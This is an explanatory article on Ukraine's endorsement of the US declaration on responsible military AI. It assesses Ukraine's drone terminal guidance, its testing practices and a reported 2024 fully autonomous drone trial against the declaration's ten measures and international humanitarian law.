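# Ukraine's endorsement of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

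## The declaration and Ukraine's endorsement

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a two-page statement of good practice for armed forces that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States drafted it in 2023 and invited other governments to endorse it. Endorsing states accept the declaration publicly but take on no new legal duty. Close to sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Ukraine, which has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022 and uses AI in some of its drones. Unlike most endorsing states, which are at peace and can apply the declaration to systems they may field one day, Ukraine has to reconcile it with weapons already in use at the front.

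The final form of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* applies to "military AI capabilities". According to a commentary of the same title by two US defence officials, one of whom helped to develop the text, the phrase covers everything from weapons and intelligence analysis to payroll software (Steene and Jenks, 2023). The declaration treats autonomy as a spectrum on which a system operates without further human intervention after activation. Last-stage guidance, which steers a drone to a target a person has already chosen even if the radio link fails, falls somewhere on that spectrum. A fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets with no further human decision once activated, is further along it. Targeting software, which gathers battlefield data and proposes or ranks targets for people to decide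 on, is also a military AI capability, although it destroys nothing itself.

### From twelve points to ten

The State Department presented a first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Its ideas came from five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020 and from similar NATO principles. American officials wanted guardrails that would let armies keep using AI under existing law. Many other governments and campaign groups wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and an official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the US text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law,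 observed that no state had come forward to endorse the declaration by October.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve points of the February version. Two came off the list while the United States negotiated the wording with other governments. One was a promise to keep humans in control of every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes its removal to governments that did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. The other was a commitment to keep discussing implementation. Depp counts it as abandoned, but it remains among the commitments at the end of the final text, without a reference to exports of military AI.

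Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the smaller edits affect it more. The November text dropped "publish" from the February statement that states should "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. It also removed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the point on appropriate care. The February text said engineers should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behaved in unintended ways, but the November text mentions deactivation only as an example of an appropriate safeguard.

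Some of the changes strengthened the text. The negotiators added a sentence on using AI to better protect civilians and a warning about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without judging it themselves. They also wanted design records to be transparent as well as auditable, which Depp regards as a stronger commitment to accountability.

### The ten measures

Each of the ten measures opens with the words "States should". In plain language they come to this:

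| Measure | What endorsing states should do |
|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt these principles and put them into practice |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews so that their use of AI complies with international law, and consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, weapons included |
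| D | Take early steps to reduce unintended bias |
| E | See that the people who develop, deploy and use these systems take appropriate care |
| F | Keep methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel |
| G | Train those who use a system, or approve its use, to know its limits, judge the context and resist automation bias |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them |
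| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously throughout a system's life, and monitor systems that go on learning |
| J | Put safeguards in place against failure, such as the means to detect unintended consequences and to shut a system down |

International humanitarian law, mentioned in measure B, is the binding law of armed conflict. It includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack. In a legal review, a state checks that its use of a weapon would be lawful before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct such reviews. Steene and Jenks treat reviews as one way of meeting measure B, along with training in the law and channels for reporting violations.

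Their commentary settles several other points that the wording leaves open. Measure C covers development and deployment but not use. Their example is a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's revision, described that procedure as "a huge bureaucratic lift" in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. Measure D covers only "unintended" bias because an army might want its personnel software to favour, say, air defence specialists for promotion. Measure F gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. Measures H and I go together because testers can do more with a system that has a defined purpose. Under I and J, the worse a failure would be, the more rigorous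 the testing and the stronger the safeguards should be.

The document ends with a second list, which sets out what endorsing states "will" do rather than what states "should" do. They will implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI. They will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about how they are implementing it. They will also keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them among other governments. On Steene and Jenks's reading of measure A, endorsement requires work inside the armed forces as well as a political gesture.

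### When Ukraine endorsed

Ukraine was not among the roughly thirty initial endorsing states that Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* notes that Ukraine and Israel were missing and speculates that both had stayed out because they were already using AI in war. Ukraine endorsed the declaration soon afterward.

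On 13 November the State Department published a longer list, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which names 45 states besides the United States but again omits Ukraine. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news report of 22 November, put the total at 47, and Horowitz put it at 51 in early January 2024. Neither named the new endorsers. In March 2024, in the week before the endorsing states first met, the trade outlet Breaking Defense reported 53 and mentioned Ukraine among them. It also mentioned Bahrain and New Zealand, which are missing from the November list too, so the unnamed forty-seventh state could have been any of these three or another country.

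*Ukraine dominates battlefield technology development and testing on global stage* (Rubryka, 23 March 2024) and *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing* (Ukrinform) both carried a Ukrainian defence ministry statement that 46 countries, including Ukraine, had signed the declaration "last year". The statement cannot be right as it stands, because 46 was the US total on 13 November 2023, counting the United States but not Ukraine. Perhaps the ministry had the year right but reused an old number, in which case Ukraine joined in the last seven weeks of 2023. Or perhaps its press office took both the number and the year from the November announcement and assumed that Ukraine had been part of it.

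Ukraine's endorsement can safely be dated to after 13 November 2023 and before the middle of March 2024. The ministry's account points to the end of 2023, though it may not be reliable. The evidence does not support a date of "by November 2023", because Ukraine would have had to join in the second half of that month, and the only evidence for this is that one unnamed state did.

The March meeting was held behind closed doors at the University of Maryland on the 19th and 20th. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries and 54 endorsing states. The endorsing states planned three working groups and shared out the chairs among the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain.

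In her speech there, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, said that Ukraine uses AI to save lives by developing defence technology, while Russia uses it in Shahed drones that hit hospitals, schools and orphanages, according to Ukrinform. She called Ukraine a world leader in testing new technology in battle and said that some of its AI for uncrewed systems was already in use at the front. The ministry added that Russia's absence from the signatories was telling. Ukrinform's account does not describe how Ukraine meant to carry out the ten measures.

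### What the text means for a state at war

The declaration has no wartime exemption, so a government that endorses it cannot reasonably treat its own war as a special case. The opening paragraph states that the use of AI in armed conflict must comply with international humanitarian law, and measure B explicitly covers civilians in armed conflict.

The declaration still leaves a country at war a good deal of room. It is non-binding, and six of its ten measures (B, C, E, G, I and J) contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", as does the promise to release information. Steene and Jenks tie what is appropriate mainly to the consequences of failure. That standard gives a country little reason to test less because it is under attack, since software that guides a weapon needs more testing than payroll software even in wartime. On measure E, however, they quote a Pentagon strategy that couples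 care with AI development "at the pace the Department needs", so a Ukrainian official could fairly argue that the American reading also allows for speed.

American officials have also stressed in a fact sheet that the declaration preserves the right of self-defence. The declaration itself does not include this assurance, although a non-binding text could hardly remove that right.

The declaration calls for armed forces to use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", so that people remain answerable for what it does. It does not require a person to approve each attack beforehand, the arrangement known as a human in the loop. Measure G comes closest, by calling for trained personnel to make judgments suited to the context. But a commander who understood a weapon well, and decided to launch it in a particular place for a particular purpose, could arguably satisfy G without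 ever seeing the target. A fully autonomous weapon is therefore compatible with the declaration if the state behind it has done the legal, supervisory and testing work. The February text's phrase about "appropriate levels" of human judgment, since dropped, would have given critics only slightly more to rely on, because it is also vague.

A sceptic would doubt that the declaration can restrain a country that fears for its existence, and would expect such a country to use whatever works and leave the audits for later. This is because restraint that the enemy does not match loses lives and territory now, and a pledge without penalties gives the country no opposing reason to hold back. The Dutch defence minister made a more general version of the point at the 2026 REAIM summit, speaking of a "prisoner's dilemma" in remarks that Dawn carried from Reuters. In such a dilemma, everyone would gain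 from shared restraint, but nobody wants to be the only one showing it.

The usual answer is that the core of the declaration is already law. As Steene and Jenks point out, all states have obligations under the law of armed conflict. Its fundamental principles are customary law, which applies even to states that have signed no treaty. Self-defence may justify fighting, but the law of armed conflict governs how a country fights and applies to the defender as much as to the invader. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armies may gradually come to accept limited human judgment and substitute probabilities for the assessments that the law requires.

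Ukraine itself has not claimed an exemption. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it described self-defence as the sole purpose of its military AI. The dangers it listed in the same document included the hasty integration of underdeveloped AI into weapons, flawed target identification, and a loss of human control through excessive reliance on machines.

This answer works well for measure B but less well for the rest. Senior oversight, auditable design records and training against automation bias are mostly matters of good administration, and a state could neglect them for a long time before anyone could show that it had broken the law. Governments do not even agree that the law requires human control. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider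 human control and judgment implicit in humanitarian law, while the United States regards them as useful guidance. The sceptic therefore has a point about these parts of the declaration, and Ukraine's compliance will depend largely on whether it sees an advantage in complying. It should see one in measure I, which covers effectiveness as well as safety, because an army short of weapons has good reason to find out whether they work.

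### The declaration since 2024

The United States intended the Maryland meeting to be the first in an annual series, with other endorsing states hosting later meetings and smaller groups working in between. In October 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks still reported progress, and close to 60 nations had endorsed the declaration (DefenseScoop, 2024). It is unclear whether the full group has met again.

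The next US administration took a different tone. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered in October, rejected global governance of AI and described the country as the "gold standard" for responsible military use of AI. It did not mention the declaration, and neither did the United States' *Explanation of vote* against a UN resolution on AI in the military domain. In the explanation, American diplomats objected to settling AI's future through the UN, which they called "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reported that Russia also voted against the resolution. It passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations record. Ukraine had co-sponsored the previous year's resolution on the subject.

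The United States objected to the UN in particular, and in the same explanation it welcomed talks on military AI elsewhere. That would include the declaration's own meetings and the REAIM summits, but the United States has pulled back from REAIM too. Ukraine and the United States both supported the documents from the first two summits, the Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) and the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024). At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed Pathways to Action. The United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and delegates said that strains between Washington and its European allies had made other governments hesitate. More countries have signed since. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, against more than 60 for the Seoul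 text, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Ukraine.

Pathways to Action is also non-binding, and much of it resembles measures A to J, such as legal reviews, training and testing against defined uses. It is more explicit about the human role, stating that decision-support software "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It also commits states to keeping audit trails with a mechanism for reporting incidents, and encourages each government to name a focal point for responsible AI. Since endorsing the US declaration, Ukraine has therefore accepted somewhat more specific commitments through REAIM, whose latest text the United States declined to sign.

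There is much less evidence of how Ukraine has implemented the declaration at home. Its 2025 submission to the UN was a natural place to report this, since Ukraine was responding to a resolution on military AI. In the submission, the government confirmed that it was an endorsing state and listed the other texts it had supported. It did not say whether its armed forces had adopted the ten principles, as measure A provides, and it described no reviews, training or testing. Ukraine has a national plan for developing AI, but the government approved it in 2020, three years before the declaration.

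None of this proves that Ukraine has not done the work. Armies at war keep quiet about their weapons, and endorsing states promise only "appropriate" information. The declaration also sets up no inspection body or complaints procedure, so outsiders have little to judge Ukraine by except the systems it fields and what its officials and manufacturers disclose about them.

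## Drones that finish an attack after a person picks the target

Last-stage guidance is the most common form of autonomy in Ukraine's drones. Ukraine wants it because small attack drones depend on a radio link to the pilot, and Russian jamming often breaks that link before the drone reaches its target.

### Who decides what in one attack

CEPA, a Washington policy institute, describes an attack by a drone unit of Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade. A reconnaissance drone picked up movement at a tree line, and a vehicle appeared on its operator's screen. The unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, ordered a strike, and an attack drone took off about 20 kilometres away. The link was poor as the attack drone closed in, but its software stayed locked on the vehicle and the drone dived. Other drones confirmed the hit.

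*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the pilot's role, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for the target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The software then follows the chosen object and steers toward it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts, and if the link fails, the drone continues toward the target on its own.

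The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* also describes drones that can complete an attack after losing contact, with a human operator making the final decision on the target and the attack.

Onboard target recognition operates earlier than last-stage guidance and affects the choice of target. The software scans the picture, classifies objects as, for example, vehicles or people, and points them out to the pilot. Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator needed"), an October 2026 article for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiast who likes that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all. The pilot may therefore be approving a target that only the software has noticed, whereas with last-stage guidance alone the pilot must have found it.

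Some products combine the two. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that members of the Khartiia brigade have described drones whose software helps to pick out a particular target, locks on and completes the attack, with or without a pilot. Long-range drones are also unclear. The ministry told Euromaidan Press (2026) that operators control these drones at first and onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once the drone reaches a set grid. This is last-stage guidance over a longer distance if planners have already chosen a particular building, but the software is selecting the target if they have chosen only the area. Bondar's interviews support the first reading, at least for early 2025, when an operator of one long-range type described working from a 15-to-20-page plan for each target.

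### How many drones have it

The firmest figure is from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, according to CSIS. That was equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, but she cautioned that the 2024 total might have been much higher than 10,000 (Breaking Defense, 2025). By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million small attack drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so a million would have been less than a quarter of that output.

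Accounts differ on when drones with last-stage guidance came into large-scale use. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported that drones were "still mostly flown by pilots" in June 2026, but this does not show how many had last-stage guidance, since a pilot also flies those drones for most of their journey.

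Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets, and more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones, according to the ministry's latest figures, which LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reported on 18 August. The ministry wants all front-line drones to have such software, but it did not disclose how many do. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones account for over 95% of strikes, reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), covers drones of every kind, so it does not show how many have the software.

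### How often they hit

The published hit rates come from people who fly, build or promote the drones. Besides CSIS, the main sources are Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarizes reporting by Forbes magazine, and *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media.

| Hit rate | What it covers | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
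| 10–20% | Drones without guidance | Estimate by soldiers and companies, in CSIS |
| 30–50% | Drones without guidance, highly skilled pilots | Estimate by front-line operators, in CSIS |
| 70–80% | Drones with guidance | Estimate by soldiers and companies, in CSIS |
| 80% | Drones with guidance | Developers' claim, in Euromaidan Press |
| Up to 95% | Interceptors that attack aircraft and other drones, with AI assistance | UNITED24 Media, without a named source |

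None of these comes with trial data that an outsider could check. Bondar concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but that is right only if 20% of unguided strikes succeed. If only 10% do, a guided strike would be seven to eight times as likely to succeed, and compared with an unguided strike by the best pilots, it could be less than twice as likely.

The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Jamming reportedly brings down at least half of small attack drones before they reach the target, so a rate that includes only drones that got close enough to lock on will be much higher than one that includes every launch. It is unclear which rate the interviewees were estimating. They also defined a hit loosely, as operators spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably strike the tank or trench but perhaps not the intended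 part of it.

Guidance software very likely helps pilots, and it helps a good deal when the pilot is inexperienced or the link is bad. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who said there was "absolutely no way" to have made one 20-kilometre strike without it. But Reuters described the target only as "what appeared to be a Russian tank", and guidance software cannot correct a pilot who has marked the wrong target.

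### What goes wrong

By autumn 2026, the people who use and sell this software sounded confident. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software, gave LB.ua an interview in October under a headline saying that the software's development could no longer be stopped. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published in September by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, was more cautious, judging that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

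The more specific complaints date from 2025. The Institute for the Study of War reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing and had trouble getting drones to follow moving targets. The manufacturer also found that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, half the distance that the enthusiast on Radio Svoboda praised a year and a half later. A National Guard drone commander who gave the name Michael told Forbes that his unit's tests were "quite inconclusive" because the software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background.

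The German broadcaster DW recounts press reports about 2025 trials of the HX-2, a drone made by the German company Helsing. In those reports, Ukrainian soldiers complained that many of the drones crashed soon after takeoff or were unfit to fly. Helsing rejected the reports and called the first results "encouraging".

Recognition software can also mistake one kind of person for another. In Nover's 2025 interview, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar recalled that the software had classed a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the military concluded that it could not leave such decisions to a machine. She attributed the caution more to safety than to ethics, because false positives were still far too common.

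Last-stage guidance can fail in a different way, by losing the object the pilot marked and following something else. In the best-known example, footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris.

### How Ukraine tests and approves the software

Ukraine approves drones quickly. According to CSIS, the authorities approved 140 drone systems in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. Most of these approvals probably had little to do with AI. The military has begun to register each guidance software module as a separate item, with guidelines on installing and using it, so that it can buy the modules in quantity. Bondar presents these rules mainly as a way to speed up purchasing.

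The testing is more careful than that pace suggests. A defence ministry team called Avengers built a large set of labelled battlefield footage to train recognition software, and a separate set to test it. The test set shares no footage with the training set and includes hard cases such as camouflaged tanks, so the team can measure how often a model raises a false alarm. More than 100 companies also have access to the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure service where developers train and test their models on real data, with a focus on intercepting aerial targets. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, described the Dataroom to Reuters as "the place where you can understand whether your system works".

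After that, testing moves to the front. Companies collect complaints from pilots and retrain their models on new footage, partly because both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage.

### Well-defined uses

Measure H calls for explicit, well-defined uses. Simple last-stage guidance fits that about as well as any military AI could, because the software's only task is to stay on the object the pilot marked.

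Products that also recognise targets or can work without a pilot fit Measure H less well, because two units could use the same drone under very different rules. Selling the software separately from the drone also makes the measure harder to meet. One maker told CSIS that fitting its product to a new model of drone takes from several weeks to a month, so the companies do engineer for the particular drone. But Measure H also covers purpose, and Ukraine could meet it by stating, for each product, what kinds of target it is for, where crews may use it and when a pilot must be watching. The ministry's ban on fully autonomous operation sets an outer limit but does not specify these details.

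### Rigorous testing

There is a good case that Ukraine's fast field testing meets measure I in wartime. No test range in a peaceful country can reproduce the jamming, smoke and camouflage of this front, so testers learn most in combat. Frequent updates are a form of life-cycle testing, and an army that certified one version and did not update it for a year would be using software trained on last year's decoys. Delay also gets people killed, and the older alternatives, such as a drone that falls wherever it loses its link, are hardly safe.

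Combat tests effectiveness far better than safety. A crew soon learns whether it destroyed the tank, but it is much less likely to learn why a drone that lost contact went somewhere else, because the drone is gone and often nobody was watching. Follow-up flights help only where a unit has drones to spare. Crews can also learn to use the guidance in as little as half an hour, so some of the people reporting back will know little about how it fails.

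Frequent updates make this worse, because good results for one version may not hold for the next. A model retrained to ignore a new decoy may have become worse at something it did well before. Rigorous testing would mean running each version against the same hard cases before crews fly it, and recording its errors. This need not take long, and Ukraine already has the test footage. The ministry's August statement does not mention any rule requiring updates to pass such a check, and it gives no error rates.

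Ukraine can reasonably claim to meet measure I on effectiveness, perhaps more so than armies that have never used their systems in combat. Its claim on safety is weak because it rests on errors that crews happened to notice. Even effectiveness can be hard to establish. Soldiers and the manufacturer contradict each other about the HX-2, and there is no public test result to decide between them.

### When the link fails and a civilian comes near

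Suppose a pilot marks a truck, jamming cuts the drone's video link, and a civilian then walks up to the truck. The pilot might have recognised the civilian but can no longer see the scene. The software still receives images from the drone's camera, but it is designed to keep the drone on the truck.

A person approved this attack beforehand, so there was a human in the loop in the usual sense. But Bondar told Nover that the common view among Ukrainian officers is that a person must also be able to step in and stop a strike. Nobody can do that once the link is lost, and she acknowledges in her own study that the drone then "proceeds without a human in the loop".

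Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot who has lost the video feed cannot see either of these things. Artillery crews are in the same position once they have fired, and the law does not forbid artillery. But the pilot has to make the judgment earlier. A pilot who expects to lose the link should consider, before marking the target, who might come near it by the time the drone hits.

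That time is short if the software takes over for only the last several hundred metres, the distance Litnarovych (2026) gives, and longer for products that lock on from a kilometre or more. Location also matters, because few civilians walk between front-line trenches, but TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* describes AI-assisted attacks on trucks and fuel tankers up to 150 miles behind the front, where civilian traffic is much more likely. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, the weapons technology specialist Amy McAuliffe (2026) fears that the incentives to add autonomy will entirely displace human decisions about proportionate force and non-combatants.

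Under measure H, Ukraine could limit long unsupervised approaches to places where civilians are unlikely to appear. Under measure I, it could test what the software does when a second person or vehicle enters the camera's view. The ministry's description of last-stage guidance does not mention a function that would break off the attack in that case.

Ukraine also has drones that largely avoid the problem. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), drones controlled through a cable made up 70% of the drones the National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Jamming cannot cut the cable connection, so as long as the cable holds, the pilot can see who is near the target and turn away.

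## The 2024 test of drones that picked their own targets

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a Ukrainian drone-maker's account of an attack in which software, rather than a pilot, chose the targets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice of the article, the test took place two years earlier and involved drones set to destroy anything in a given area. If the account is true, Ukraine tested a fully autonomous weapon on Russian soldiers within a year of endorsing the declaration.

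### What the drone-maker described

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, described the one-off test at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator" mode, in which the software looked for targets and attacked them. The people who launched them had no video feed or control link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

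People therefore chose the area, mode and launch time, and the software chose whom and what to attack. With last-stage guidance, by contrast, a pilot marks a particular vehicle or trench before the software takes over.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. Ukraine had endorsed the declaration by mid-March that year, so the test came after the endorsement unless Kokhanovskyy's "two years" was off by several months.

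### How good the evidence is

This whole account comes from Kokhanovskyy. In August 2026, the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media wrote that his statements were still the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way. Small Wars Journal's first note on the story, *Line Crossed?* (2026), said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, but that manufacturer was Kokhanovskyy himself. Later coverage in several languages is also based on his interview.

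PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* ("Ukraine tested fully autonomous killer drones two years ago") reports that he has first-hand information about the test, although his present company took no part in it. It is unclear whether he was there or heard about it from people who were. He makes drones for a living and gains from a story about how deadly they can be, but if he were inventing one, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck.

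The follow-up flight is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pilot who sees two bodies on a busy front can't easily tell whether an autonomous drone, a piloted one or a shell killed them. If each target took one drone, about seven of the ten drones hit nothing that the pilots found. Those drones may have crashed, missed, or struck something outside the inspected area. This is hard to reconcile with Kokhanovskyy's other remark, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

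Better evidence may not exist. Gerald Mako points out in the longer Small Wars Journal article that such weapons can leave no video or operator's log. Even the Ukrainian army might struggle to reconstruct what each drone did.

Kyiv had not confirmed the test when Mako wrote in August, and he thought it unlikely that it would. The closest thing to a military response came from a Ukrainian commander quoted in Ars Technica, whose remarks the news site InternetUA relayed. He said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions, and that the military takes great care to avoid civilian casualties. His remarks about his own pilots' current practice neither confirm nor deny the 2024 test.

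The account also leaves out who authorised the test and how anyone established that there were no civilians in the area. Chasiv Yar is a town, so the organisers could not assume that everyone nearby was a soldier.

A test of roughly this kind probably happened, since a Ukrainian manufacturer had little reason to invent such an awkward story at his own embassy's event. It is much less certain that the drones killed anyone, because one man's recollection is not enough to establish it.

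### How the test fares against the declaration

The declaration does not require a human in the loop, so letting software pick the targets did not by itself breach it. Whether the test complied depends on how people prepared it and what could have stopped the drones after launch.

The test fell furthest short of Measure J, on safeguards against failure. Without a link to the drones or a picture from them, nobody could have noticed them turning toward a Ukrainian position or a civilian's car, or called them back. A mistake could have been discovered only in the inspection afterwards, when it was too late to prevent it.

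Ukraine could answer that J does not require a way to switch a system off. A drone that stops attacking at the edge of a fixed area, or after a fixed time, has a different safeguard. Kokhanovskyy mentioned an area, but in the remarks Tom's Hardware published, he did not say whether the software would have stopped attacking at its boundary or whether the area was only where the search began. Unless the software had a limit of this kind, the test did not meet J.

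Whether the test was consistent with Measure B, on complying with international law, depends on how literally one takes "everything it sees". Software that attacks everything does not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Clearing the area of civilians would not be enough, because humanitarian law also protects medics, and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. An army may shell a trench without seeing who is in it, and a shell may kill a wounded man by chance, but software that searches for people would select him as a target.

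But Kokhanovskyy may have been exaggerating. The software may have attacked only certain kinds of object, and the organisers may have watched the area for days and seen only Russian infantry. In that case, a lawyer could defend the attack, at least under the American view that the law does not itself require human control. Taken at face value, his words raise doubts about whether the test complied with measure B, but they do not prove that the attack was unlawful.

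Measure C, on senior oversight, clearly applies. A weapon that picks people to kill is a high-consequence system, and a trial is part of development even if the army never adopts the weapon. Ukraine met the measure if the general staff or the ministry approved the test after a proper review, but not if a brigade commander and a manufacturer arranged it between themselves. Outsiders can't judge whether Ukraine complied without knowing who ordered the test.

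Mako also warns that when software selects the target, investigators may find it hard to divide responsibility among the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state, even though commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use. Senior oversight helps because a named person has accepted the risk.

### Ukraine's duty of legal review

The legal review part of measure B binds Ukraine even without the declaration, because Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I. Article 36 of the protocol requires this review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare.

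The duty to review a weapon therefore begins well before it enters service, and a trial on enemy soldiers already counts as use. If the test took place, Ukraine should have reviewed the weapon first. It could not have relied on an earlier review of the same quadcopter, since that review would have assumed that a pilot, rather than software, chose the target. Reviewers would have needed to know what the software could tell apart, how often it was wrong, and where and for how long its users meant to let it search.

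Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its reviews, and few armies would want to describe a secret weapon in public. Kokhanovskyy's account does not mention a review, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because a drone-maker might not have known about it. Ukraine's 2025 submission to the UN did not describe its reviews either. There is some reason to doubt that a review took place, because the authorities approved drones so quickly in 2024 that lawyers had little time for any drone that raised a new legal question.

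### Does Ukraine ban fully autonomous attacks?

UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets. It also says in the same article that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. In 2025, a former government adviser said that no regulation limited military AI at all.

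The first two statements are compatible. A ministry can forbid one practice without having a policy. A policy would also define an autonomous weapon, specify who may approve exceptions and set the tests a system must pass. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does much of this, though Mako complains that even the directive leaves "appropriate" human judgment vague. Definitions matter because states have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there was "clearly" a need for clarity.

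The adviser's remark is harder to reconcile with the ministry's rule. The ministry may have introduced the rule later, or the adviser may not have counted an internal instruction as regulation. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Small Wars Journal gives the rule's date or legal form. If it dates from after the adviser's remark, Ukraine had no rule on autonomy for the 2024 test to break.

Descriptions of its content also differ. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of interception. That wording cannot be right, because it would ban last-stage guidance, which the same ministry wants on every front-line drone. UNITED24 Media's version, in which a person must verify the target, is more plausible. But the rule must allow the person to do this before the software takes over, because otherwise any drone that lost its link on the way in would break it.

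Other officials at the June 2026 press event said government decision-makers were discussing with defence companies how to loosen the restriction, according to Tom's Hardware. UNITED24 Media still described the ban as current in August. The rule comes from the ministry, so the government could presumably relax it without going to parliament. Relaxing it would not conflict with the declaration, which is less strict on this point than Ukraine's own rule.

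### What Ukraine has told other governments

About a year after the reported test, Ukraine told the UN that competition in military AI risked a more dangerous arms race and, in particular, "the emergence of fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention". It also listed as dangers flawed target identification, cyberattacks that could interfere with a weapon's ability to be selective, and the lack of any multilateral framework to control the spread of weapons with built-in AI.

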